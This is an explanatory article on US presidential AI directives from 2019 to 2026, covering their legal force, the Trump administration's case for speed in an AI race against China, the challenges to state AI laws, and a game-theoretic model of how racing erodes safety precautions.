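# US presidential policy on AI: competition, safety and binding force

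## What presidential directives on AI are and whom they can bind

A presidential directive is a written instruction from the US president to executive branch officials and agencies. The Congressional Research Service, in *Presidential Directives* (2019), traces the practice to 1789, when George Washington ordered the officers he had inherited to report on their departments. Donald Trump signed the first executive order devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) in February 2019. Since then, he and Joe Biden have issued several orders and national security memoranda on AI research, the government's own use of AI, the armed forces, and the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day.

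Rivalry, above all with China, is a recurring theme in these documents. The administration's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The documents also contain assurances about safety, testing and military use. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promised both "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" and rigorous oversight. The value of such assurances depends on whom they bind. A provision binds only those who must obey it and who face some consequence for a breach, so any description of a provision as binding needs to name the agency or company bound. Who is bound can change between two sentences of the same document.

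### From executive order to signed accord

The best-known kind of directive is the executive order, which the president signs and which is normally published in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress, that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders. The power is widely accepted anyway. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy established in 1962, a draft goes first to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects comments from other agencies. Justice Department lawyers then check its legality. Three drafts and three rounds of comments are common, so the choice between "shall" and "may" in a finished order is usually deliberate. Presidents can skip the procedure without legal consequence, and some important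 orders have been issued without it.

A national security memorandum is a presidential instruction to the defence and intelligence agencies. Presidents keep renaming the series: George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama Presidential Policy Directives, Biden National Security Memoranda (NSM) and Trump National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPM). The name has no legal effect. *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), by the Department of Justice lawyers who advise presidents, concludes that an instruction's force depends on its substance, not its form. It cites a 1945 finding that even a letter from Franklin Roosevelt stating the government's policy on strategic materials counted as a directive with the force of law.

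The practical difference is secrecy. The privacy group EPIC notes in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) that the government need not publish national security directives in the Federal Register and may classify them heavily. By EPIC's count in October 2025, Trump had released all but one of his second-term memoranda. But a public memorandum can have a secret part, such as the classified annex that NSPM-11 provides for, and outsiders cannot check whether an agency has obeyed instructions they cannot read.

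An OMB memorandum ranks a step lower. The budget director issues it to the heads of agencies, usually to turn a president's general order into working rules. The office also has some authority from Congress, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue guidance on AI to agencies. The current example is memorandum M-25-21, which governs AI outside national security systems. In NSPM-11, Trump told officials to keep the rules for national security systems consistent with M-25-21 where appropriate. OMB memoranda bind agencies, and the office has leverage over them because it reviews their funding requests. The memoranda affect companies only as sellers to the government.

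An action plan has even less binding force. Order 14179 of January 2025, which appears in the notes to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required Trump's advisers to write an AI action plan, but the policies in the plan are recommendations, so agencies are not bound to follow them. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) describes the plan as a policy agenda of nearly a hundred federal actions. On 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out, Trump also signed three executive orders that did contain commands, on exports of American AI, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in federal systems.

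The last form is the signed accord, in which the president and private companies sign the same promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits of their frontier models. Trump called it "morally binding" and acknowledged that nobody can legally enforce it, according to the Financial Express article *Trump renames AI to 'Super Intelligence'*. The accord is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep.

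A voluntary promise can still have indirect legal effects. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes several in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A regulator or private plaintiff could treat a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice, and if the company has public shareholders, the Securities and Exchange Commission could treat it as a material misrepresentation. Customers could copy the accord's terms into their contracts. Courts could eventually use those terms as the standard of reasonable care, even for developers that never signed. The firm presents these as risks for clients to plan around and cites no case in which one has occurred under the accord.

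### Where the authority comes from

A directive has legal force only if it draws on a power the president already holds. Richards says this power can come from Article II of the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress has delegated some of its own power. Article II gives the president executive power, command of the armed forces and the duty to see that officials faithfully execute the laws. Orders based on Article II tend to concern foreign relations or the military. Harry Truman, for example, cited his position as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948. For domestic matters, presidents usually need a statute.

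Recent AI directives open by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" without naming a particular law. That is enough for instructing subordinates but would be a weak legal basis for commanding a private firm.

The usual test of whether a president has gone too far comes from a case about steel. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the order amounted to lawmaking, which belongs to Congress. Later courts have relied more on a concurrence, an opinion that agrees with the result for its own reasons, by Justice Robert Jackson in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will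 of Congress:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its maximum, because it combines his own powers with everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president can rely only on his independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority. Jackson expected events to settle such cases more often than legal theory.
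3. The act conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied. Here presidential power is "at its lowest ebb": it consists of the president's own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

Jackson placed the seizure in the third group because Congress had already legislated on how the government could take over plants and property, and Truman had used none of those methods. The Supreme Court has since described the groups as points on a spectrum from explicit authorisation to explicit prohibition, and most disputes probably fall somewhere along it.

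One argument in the case bears on claims that a contest with a foreign power gives the president control over industry. Government lawyers argued that a president who had sent troops to Korea must also be able to secure the steel they needed. Jackson answered that the Constitution gives Congress the task of raising and supplying the forces, and that the president's military title does not make him "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". Jackson would give the president the widest latitude to use armed force against the outside world, but no such latitude to use it at home in a lawful dispute between industry and labour.

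### How an order reaches a private company

An agency head answers to the president and can be fired for disobedience, while a company's directors answer to shareholders and the law. A House committee wrote in a 1957 study, quoted by Richards, that without a grant of authority from the Constitution or a statute, a president's proclamations to private citizens are "at best hortatory". A president who wants to influence an AI developer therefore needs a statute, a contract or funding.

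Congress can give the president power over private companies by statute. The Defense Production Act, for example, authorises the president to make companies put national defence contracts first and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Trump used the act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden used it in executive order 14110 to impose a reporting duty on AI developers. Courts can defer to the president when a statute delegates power broadly. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from certain countries because the immigration statute left the president to decide when to suspend entry, for whom and for how long. That case concerned foreign affairs, where presidents have more latitude than in domestic policy.

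Contracts give the government the leverage of any large customer. In NSPM-11, Trump directed agency heads to terminate contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct contrary to the memorandum's policies. The threat is serious for developers that depend on those contracts, but developers that sell nothing to those agencies can disregard it. Courts can limit how a president uses this leverage. In 1996, a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who hired permanent replacements for lawful strikers.

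Presidents can use federal funding as leverage only to the extent that Congress lets them choose how to spend it. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. In *San Francisco v. Trump*, an appeals court held the order unconstitutional. Applying Jackson's test, it found presidential power at its lowest ebb because Congress holds the power to spend and had not let the executive add that condition.

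State governments are also outside the president's chain of command. Trump's order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), targets state laws on AI, but it does so by directing federal officials. It required the attorney general, for instance, to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The law firm Lathrop GPM advised its clients that the state laws remain enforceable until courts rule or Congress acts.

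### The closing clauses

Presidential directives on AI end with nearly identical boilerplate. It appears in order 14409 of June 2026, whose text is in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), and in NSPM-11, where the phrase "this order" remains even though the document is a memorandum. Three phrases in the boilerplate matter most.

Agencies must carry out the directive "consistent with applicable law". If a statute forbids a step, the statute overrides the directive, so an agency may do less than the directive seems to require. Another clause preserves any authority that Congress has given directly to an agency or its head.

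Implementation is also "subject to the availability of appropriations". A president can assign a task, but Congress decides whether to fund it. Richards gives the example of a legal examining unit that Roosevelt provided for by executive order in 1943. The order remained in place, but in appropriations laws from 1997 to 2009 Congress repeatedly refused to fund the unit.

The third phrase matters most to outsiders because it means the directive creates no "right or benefit" that a court could enforce against the government. If an agency misses a deadline for testing AI systems, a citizen or a safety group cannot rely on the order to sue to make the agency do the testing. Enforcement stays inside the executive branch, with the president and the officials he assigns to it.

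People can still sue to stop an agency from acting unlawfully under an order. The Supreme Court has held that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, so challengers normally sue the officers who carry out the order. An agency cannot always save an order by interpreting it narrowly. In the sanctuary case, the attorney general issued a memorandum that arguably narrowed the order, but the judges gave it no deference, in part because it contradicted the order's text and looked like a response to the lawsuit.

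### How long a directive lasts

A directive stays in force after its author leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the power to change it does so. A later president can change it with one signature. Richards traces a rule on federal contractors through four administrations. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most of them to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

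Presidential AI policy has changed quickly. Biden signed order 14110 in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, in order 14179, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, remained in effect until June 2026, when Trump replaced it and its associated guidance with NSPM-11. A company or agency that invests in complying with an order has to consider that the next president may revoke it.

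Congress can repeal an executive order that rests on delegated power, though the president can veto the repeal. It cannot directly override a directive that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone, but it can refuse to fund it. Congress can also write an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions orders against Russia, and no president can then revoke those terms by order. Congress seldom uses its power to change orders, and one study that Richards cites found that it had modified fewer than 4 percent of them.

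### Five questions to ask of any provision

The points above reduce to five questions. They apply to one provision at a time, because a document often mixes strong and weak provisions.

1. Who is the addressee? It may be an agency, a named official, a company or nobody in particular. A statement of policy in an opening section often has no addressee at all.
2. Does the verb command or invite? In order 14409 the secretary of homeland security "shall release" directives on cyber defence, while AI developers "would be able to" show their models to the government before release.
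3. Is there a deadline or a measure? Without one, it is hard to say when an agency has failed.
4. Who can enforce the provision, and with what? The president can dismiss an official, a contracting officer can end a contract, and a court can act only if some law outside the directive gives it grounds.
5. Who can withdraw it? For most directives the answer is any president, at any time.

Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, is a short example of a directive to federal agencies. Under the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, agencies "shall use" the name "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents apart from statutes, so the change is mandatory. It has no deadline, but the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a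 legal definition of the new term.

Arnold & Porter found that the order contains no penalty and places no obligation on private parties. Trump wrote on social media on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but the post changed nobody's legal duties. A later president could drop the new name at once, but only Congress can amend the definition of artificial intelligence in federal statute.

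### The main documents, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | Order 13859 | American leadership in AI |
| 3 December 2020 | Order 13960 | Trustworthy AI in the federal government |
| 30 October 2023 | Order 14110 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 24 October 2024 | NSM-25 | AI in national security |
| 23 January 2025 | Order 14179 | Removal of barriers to American leadership in AI |
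| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security |
| 11 December 2025 | Order 14365 | State AI laws and a national policy framework |
| 2 June 2026 | Order 14409 | AI innovation and cybersecurity |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | AI in the national security enterprise |
| 29 September 2026 | Order 14434 | "Super Intelligence" as the federal term for AI |

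## The case for speed: staying ahead of rivals as the main aim

Trump and his advisers treat AI mainly as a contest with other countries, above all China, and believe the main aim of US policy should be to stay ahead. On this view, safety measures are worthwhile when they help the country stay ahead or use AI with confidence. Besides Trump, the best-known advocates are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI and cryptocurrency, Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, and Marco Rubio, who signed the 2025 AI Action Plan with them as national security adviser. When the plan came out, Sacks said that to remain the leading economic and military power, "the United States must win the AI ...", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Sacks has since left the post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads the administration's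 AI task force. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

### Why a lead matters to its advocates

In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect broad economic and military benefits. They expect this to happen because countries that build on American chips and models will keep relying on American suppliers, while countries that cannot get them will turn to rivals. The military argument is deterrence, since an enemy is less likely to attack forces it expects to lose to. At the front of the plan, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security.

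The advocates also believe that American regulation slows only the United States, the current leader, because Chinese developers work under Chinese law. They expect start-ups to suffer most, because they have the fewest lawyers. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that onerous rules would protect established companies from competition and would amount to "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

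This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on American rules costing developers more than Chinese rules do, and the Action Plan gives no estimate of either cost. An American law that covers every system sold in a market also binds Chinese companies that sell there, and China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023.

The argument for speed most likely to persuade people worried about safety is that a lead gives a country time to deal with dangerous models. A country two years ahead can hold back such a model while it studies and repairs it, but one only two weeks ahead may feel unable to wait. A country that is behind has little influence over how the leader builds its systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States could use part of a healthy lead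 to work on safety.

The Action Plan makes a narrower version of this argument. It says that because the United States leads, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Officials who test those models early can then prepare defences. But developers could use the whole lead to build the next model, leaving no time for safety work, and the plan does not require them to do otherwise.

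### From "leadership" to "winning the race"

Trump's first order on AI, number 13859, appears on the web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* under the title "Maintaining American Leadership in AI". In February 2019 he described the United States as already the world leader in AI research and use, and he aimed to keep it there. He did not name the competitors and adversaries who might acquire American technology. He told research agencies to treat AI as a priority, give researchers better access to federal data and computing power, and support training for workers. He also asked for a plan on technical standards and for guidance from the budget office on how agencies should regulate AI. He assigned all of these tasks to federal officials. The order called for removing barriers to innovation while protecting civil liberties and public trust.

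Biden kept the word "leadership" but tied it to safety. His order 14110 presented managing AI's risks as a condition of enjoying its benefits. The full title of NSM-25, his 2024 memorandum on national security, puts American leadership in AI beside "the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of the technology. In that memorandum Biden also warned that the government could lose ground to strategic competitors if it adopted AI too slowly. He defined success as leading the world in developing safe AI. To that end, order 14110 imposed a reporting duty on developers, and NSM-25 provided for voluntary government testing of frontier models. In January 2025 he added order 14141, on infrastructure, which the editors' note in Counsel Stack describes as necessary to US "economic competitiveness" in AI. Trump revoked order 14141 that July.

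Trump introduced the word "dominance" in order 14179, three days into his second term. The order's title still refers to leadership, but its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Dominance suggests a wider lead over rivals than leadership does. Trump gave the purposes of dominance as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, but did not include safety. He named no rival country, and the obstacles he cited were domestic "barriers to American AI innovation" left by earlier policies.

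Order 14179 gave firm instructions. Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan. They also had to review Biden-era AI measures, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that the review found to be obstacles to US dominance, as far as the law allowed. If agencies could not do this quickly, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The budget director had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

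The Action Plan of July 2025 presented the pursuit of dominance as a race. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compared it to the space race and wrote that it was "America's to win". They named China in several places, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read the whole document as a plan for supremacy over China. The plan came closest to defining victory in its sentence about the largest ecosystem. It then gave a long list of recommendations to federal agencies.

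Trump opened executive order 14363, issued that November, by placing the country "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Genesis Mission is a project to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department must link its supercomputers and scientific data into one research platform, according to the White House fact sheet. The platform is "closed-loop", meaning that the results of one experiment inform the choice of the next. The order is also a rare case of race language leading to a deadline that an agency could visibly miss, because it gave the department 120 days to catalogue suitable datasets (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*).

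Trump signed order 14409 in June 2026, after postponing the signing in May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by attributing the American lead partly to his refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". It presents rivals as thieves as well as competitors, since its policy section includes protecting American inventions from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). In practice, the order produced a set of instructions on cyber defence.

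Order 14434, which told agencies in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence", does not mention rivals or a race. Trump wrote only that America "stands at the forefront" of a technological revolution. His stated reason for the new name was that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The Hindustan Times attributes the order to domestic opinion, citing a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

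Within a week, Trump returned to competition as the aim. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The group has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Trump did not indicate in the announcement what powers the group would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and he has ruled out federal regulation of AI even though some industry leaders have asked for it.

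The language grew stronger over these seven years, but it was often vague about who the rival was. Trump named no country in orders 14179, 14365 or 14434. The Action Plan names China but is not binding.

### The three pillars of the Action Plan

The *2025 AI Action Plan* groups its recommendations under three pillars: innovation at home, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. The main text is in AGORA (2025).

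On innovation, the plan proposed asking businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, then revising or repealing them. It also proposed reviewing investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had begun under Biden. It supported "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because they could become the standard abroad. It would also have federal agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". This last proposal would use government purchasing to influence how companies design their products, so the plan is not entirely deregulatory.

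In its infrastructure pillar, America's AI Action Plan observed that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. It recommended faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres, new sources of power, more chip factories, and data centres secure enough to resist attack by a hostile state.

The plan would promote some technology exports and restrict others. The Commerce Department would help companies offer allies complete packages of American hardware, models and software. Officials would also tighten export controls, the legal limits on selling listed goods abroad. They would consider proposals such as location checks on advanced chips and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. Advocates of speed accept these restrictions on American companies because they are meant to keep the country ahead of rivals, although they object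 to restrictions meant to protect consumers.

### Safety in a plan for speed

The plan does address safety, contrary to what some critics say. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness against inputs designed to make it fail. The plan justifies this research on the grounds that commanders cannot rely on an unpredictable system where lives are at stake, so understanding AI would let the armed forces use it more.

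Evaluation also plays a large part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with developers, would examine frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in Chinese and other foreign systems. Other recommendations include secure sites for trying out new systems, guidelines for agencies that run their own tests, and meetings at least twice a year to share methods. Another is that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

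The firmest language concerns biology. Commercial suppliers sell custom-made DNA, and someone could order the pieces of a dangerous pathogen from them. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that check the sequences and verify their customers. The danger seemed concrete enough for them to prefer a binding rule to a promise, and they wanted enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

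Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* praised such passages as forward-looking measures that increase oversight while keeping the American lead. That describes the recommendations fairly, but the research programme and the evaluations would assign work to federal agencies, and the DNA rule would bind institutions that accept federal money. None of them would require a company to let CAISI test a frontier model, or to delay a model that tested badly. Advocates of speed would reply that this is the right arrangement because officials learn about the risks without slowing developers down.

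### The order against state AI laws

The plan recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but it opposed federal interference with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. Five months later, in Executive Order 14365, Trump turned several of the plan's suggestions into commands. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it (Federal Register, 2025). He complained that 50 sets of state rules would be hard to comply with, that some states forced ideological bias into models, and that some regulated conduct outside their borders.

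The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. As far as federal law allowed, states with laws on the list would lose access to federal broadband programme money not spent on building networks. All agencies had to examine whether they could attach similar conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money.

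Trump also looked for grounds in existing federal law to override state AI rules. He told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state standards. He told the head of the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law. The theory is that when a state requires a developer to alter a model's truthful answers, it requires the developer to deceive its customers.

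Trump needed these indirect methods because an order cannot by itself cancel a state law. Article VI makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. A president's order has that force only if it rests on one of these, and Trump cited no statute that lets a president set aside state AI laws. He told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override those laws, and declared none of them void himself. The bill was to leave in place lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

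Congress had already shown reluctance to block state AI regulation when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on it from a budget bill. Rejecting a proposal does not prohibit the president from pursuing it, but in the steel case Justice Black gave weight to Congress's earlier refusal to authorise such seizures. The funding conditions could fail for lack of permission from Congress, like those in the sanctuary case. Trump's qualifying phrases about what the law allows suggest that his lawyers knew this.

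The constitutional argument about interstate commerce is also uncertain. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is generally invalid because it has large effects elsewhere. A state that applies the same AI rule to local and outside developers therefore has a reasonable defence.

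### The Justice Department in court

The department's first opportunity came from a private lawsuit. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop a 2024 Colorado law that was due to take effect on 30 June. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, the law would require developers of AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, schooling or health care, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination and to disclose how they evaluate and reduce that risk. Organisations using the systems would have to assess them every year. xAI argued that the law would violate the right to free speech by forcing it to change what its chatbot Grok expresses, and that Colorado was regulating far beyond its borders.

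The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) reports that the department's press release repeated the administration's central claim, that success "in the AI race" depends on removing barriers to innovation. The department's legal claim, however, relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not on interstate commerce or a conflict with federal regulations, the grounds that Trump had listed first in his order. The department reasoned that a company can prevent unequal outcomes between groups only by treating people differently according to race, sex or religion. Its lawyers also wrote that the law endangered the country's position as "the global AI leader", according to Prentzel (2026), in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI*. That is a policy argument, and a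 judge cannot strike down a state law because it slows an industry.

No judge had to decide the equal-protection question that spring. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because state legislators might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 27 April the magistrate judge approved an arrangement between xAI and the attorney general. Colorado would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, and xAI would delay filing its full request for that injunction, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

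Legislators then introduced a bill on 1 May that repealed the law and replaced it with a fundamentally different one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and many industries are exempt from its requirements on important decisions, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes.

The administration can fairly count this as a success, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. Legislators had amended the law before, and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. The threat of litigation probably helped people in the state who already wanted a weaker law. A state whose leaders were united behind their law might have kept fighting the lawsuit.

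The administration continued to target Colorado after the repeal. Its July 2026 proposal against state AI laws again cited the state's abandoned ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In August the Justice Department supported xAI in a second case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. This time the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of a case without making the government a party. In both states the department backed a company that had already sued.

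The department has since merged its "prior AI Task Force", probably the one that Trump ordered in December, into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, created by a memorandum of 13 October. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists the new group's duties as coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommending priorities and writing guidance for prosecutors. Challenges to state laws are not listed. They may continue as civil enforcement, but they are no longer the group's sole purpose.

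### A race without a finish line

The main objection to the case for speed is that nobody has said what would end the race. The space race had a clear finish, when American astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969. The Action Plan and orders 14179, 14365 and 14434 describe no comparable event for AI. Without one, voters cannot tell whether the policy has worked, and the argument for suspending rules until the country has won can be used indefinitely. The objection also weakens the claim that a lead gives the country time to work on safety, because if a rival might always catch up, no lead is ever large enough to give some of it up for that work.

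Advocates could reply that they are describing a condition to maintain, not an event to reach, since Trump wrote of a position to "sustain and enhance". Governments think about naval strength and national wealth in the same way. The advocates can also measure success without an end point. In their view, the United States is winning as long as it has the largest AI ecosystem and its allies build on American technology. They could also argue that a country that stopped to define victory would give its rivals time to catch up.

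This answers the complaint about the missing end date, but not the one about safety. Even in a competition with no end, the government has to decide how large a lead is enough, and the Action Plan doesn't specify a lead at which it would accept a delay for testing. The proposed measure also conflicts with export controls. Selling more chips and models abroad enlarges the American ecosystem, while export controls give up some of those sales to keep computing power from adversaries. Officials with only the goal of "winning" to guide them could defend either choice.

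## The case against the race: why competition may make AI less safe

Some researchers in AI safety and international relations believe that treating AI as a race is dangerous. Precautions take time, and a developer who expects a rival to finish first will be tempted to skip them. If every developer does this, the winner may be the one that took the fewest precautions, and if its system then goes badly wrong, the losers suffer too. The Action Plan and several of Trump's orders make victory the aim of policy. Researchers who hold this view object to that aim, though they can still accept that the United States and China compete.

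### A model of the race

The standard formal version of the argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and described the contest with five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team draws it at random between 0 and µ.
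- µ (the Greek letter mu) measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 point for its own success, 1 − *e* for a rival's success and nothing after a disaster, whoever caused it. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

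Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and *e* both at 1. Team A draws a capability of 0.8 and team B draws 0.5, and each knows both numbers. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. B would do so because it gets nothing if A wins, and a small chance of success is better than that. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, where B can no longer gain by overtaking it, and A wins the race with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

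If the enmity is halved, B gets half a point when A succeeds, so it would rather let a fairly careful rival win than gamble recklessly. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can expect 0.3 points by standing aside and slightly less by overtaking. A can therefore choose 0.6 without giving B a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

Knowing more about their own or a rival's capability can lead teams to take more risk. With enmity back at 1, if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.4 and the chance rises to 60 percent. A team without this information picks a level that suits an average race, while a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety further.

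These figures describe one draw. Averaged over all possible draws with µ at 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ *en* | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own capability | *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | lead ÷ *e* | 67% | 42% | 83% |

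More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The model supports the claim that sensible teams can end up running a large risk of a disaster that none of them wants. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for real developers.

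People in a laboratory behave somewhat like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but they built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not just from a taste for risk. But players who chose unsafe development endangered only themselves. A developer of dangerous AI also endangers its rivals, and the experiment cannot show how people would act if their choices put others at risk.

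### Whether a lead pays for safety

One result of the model supports the advocates of speed. When teams know each other's capabilities, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions, and a lead of at least *e* lets it take every precaution and still win. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to improve safety.

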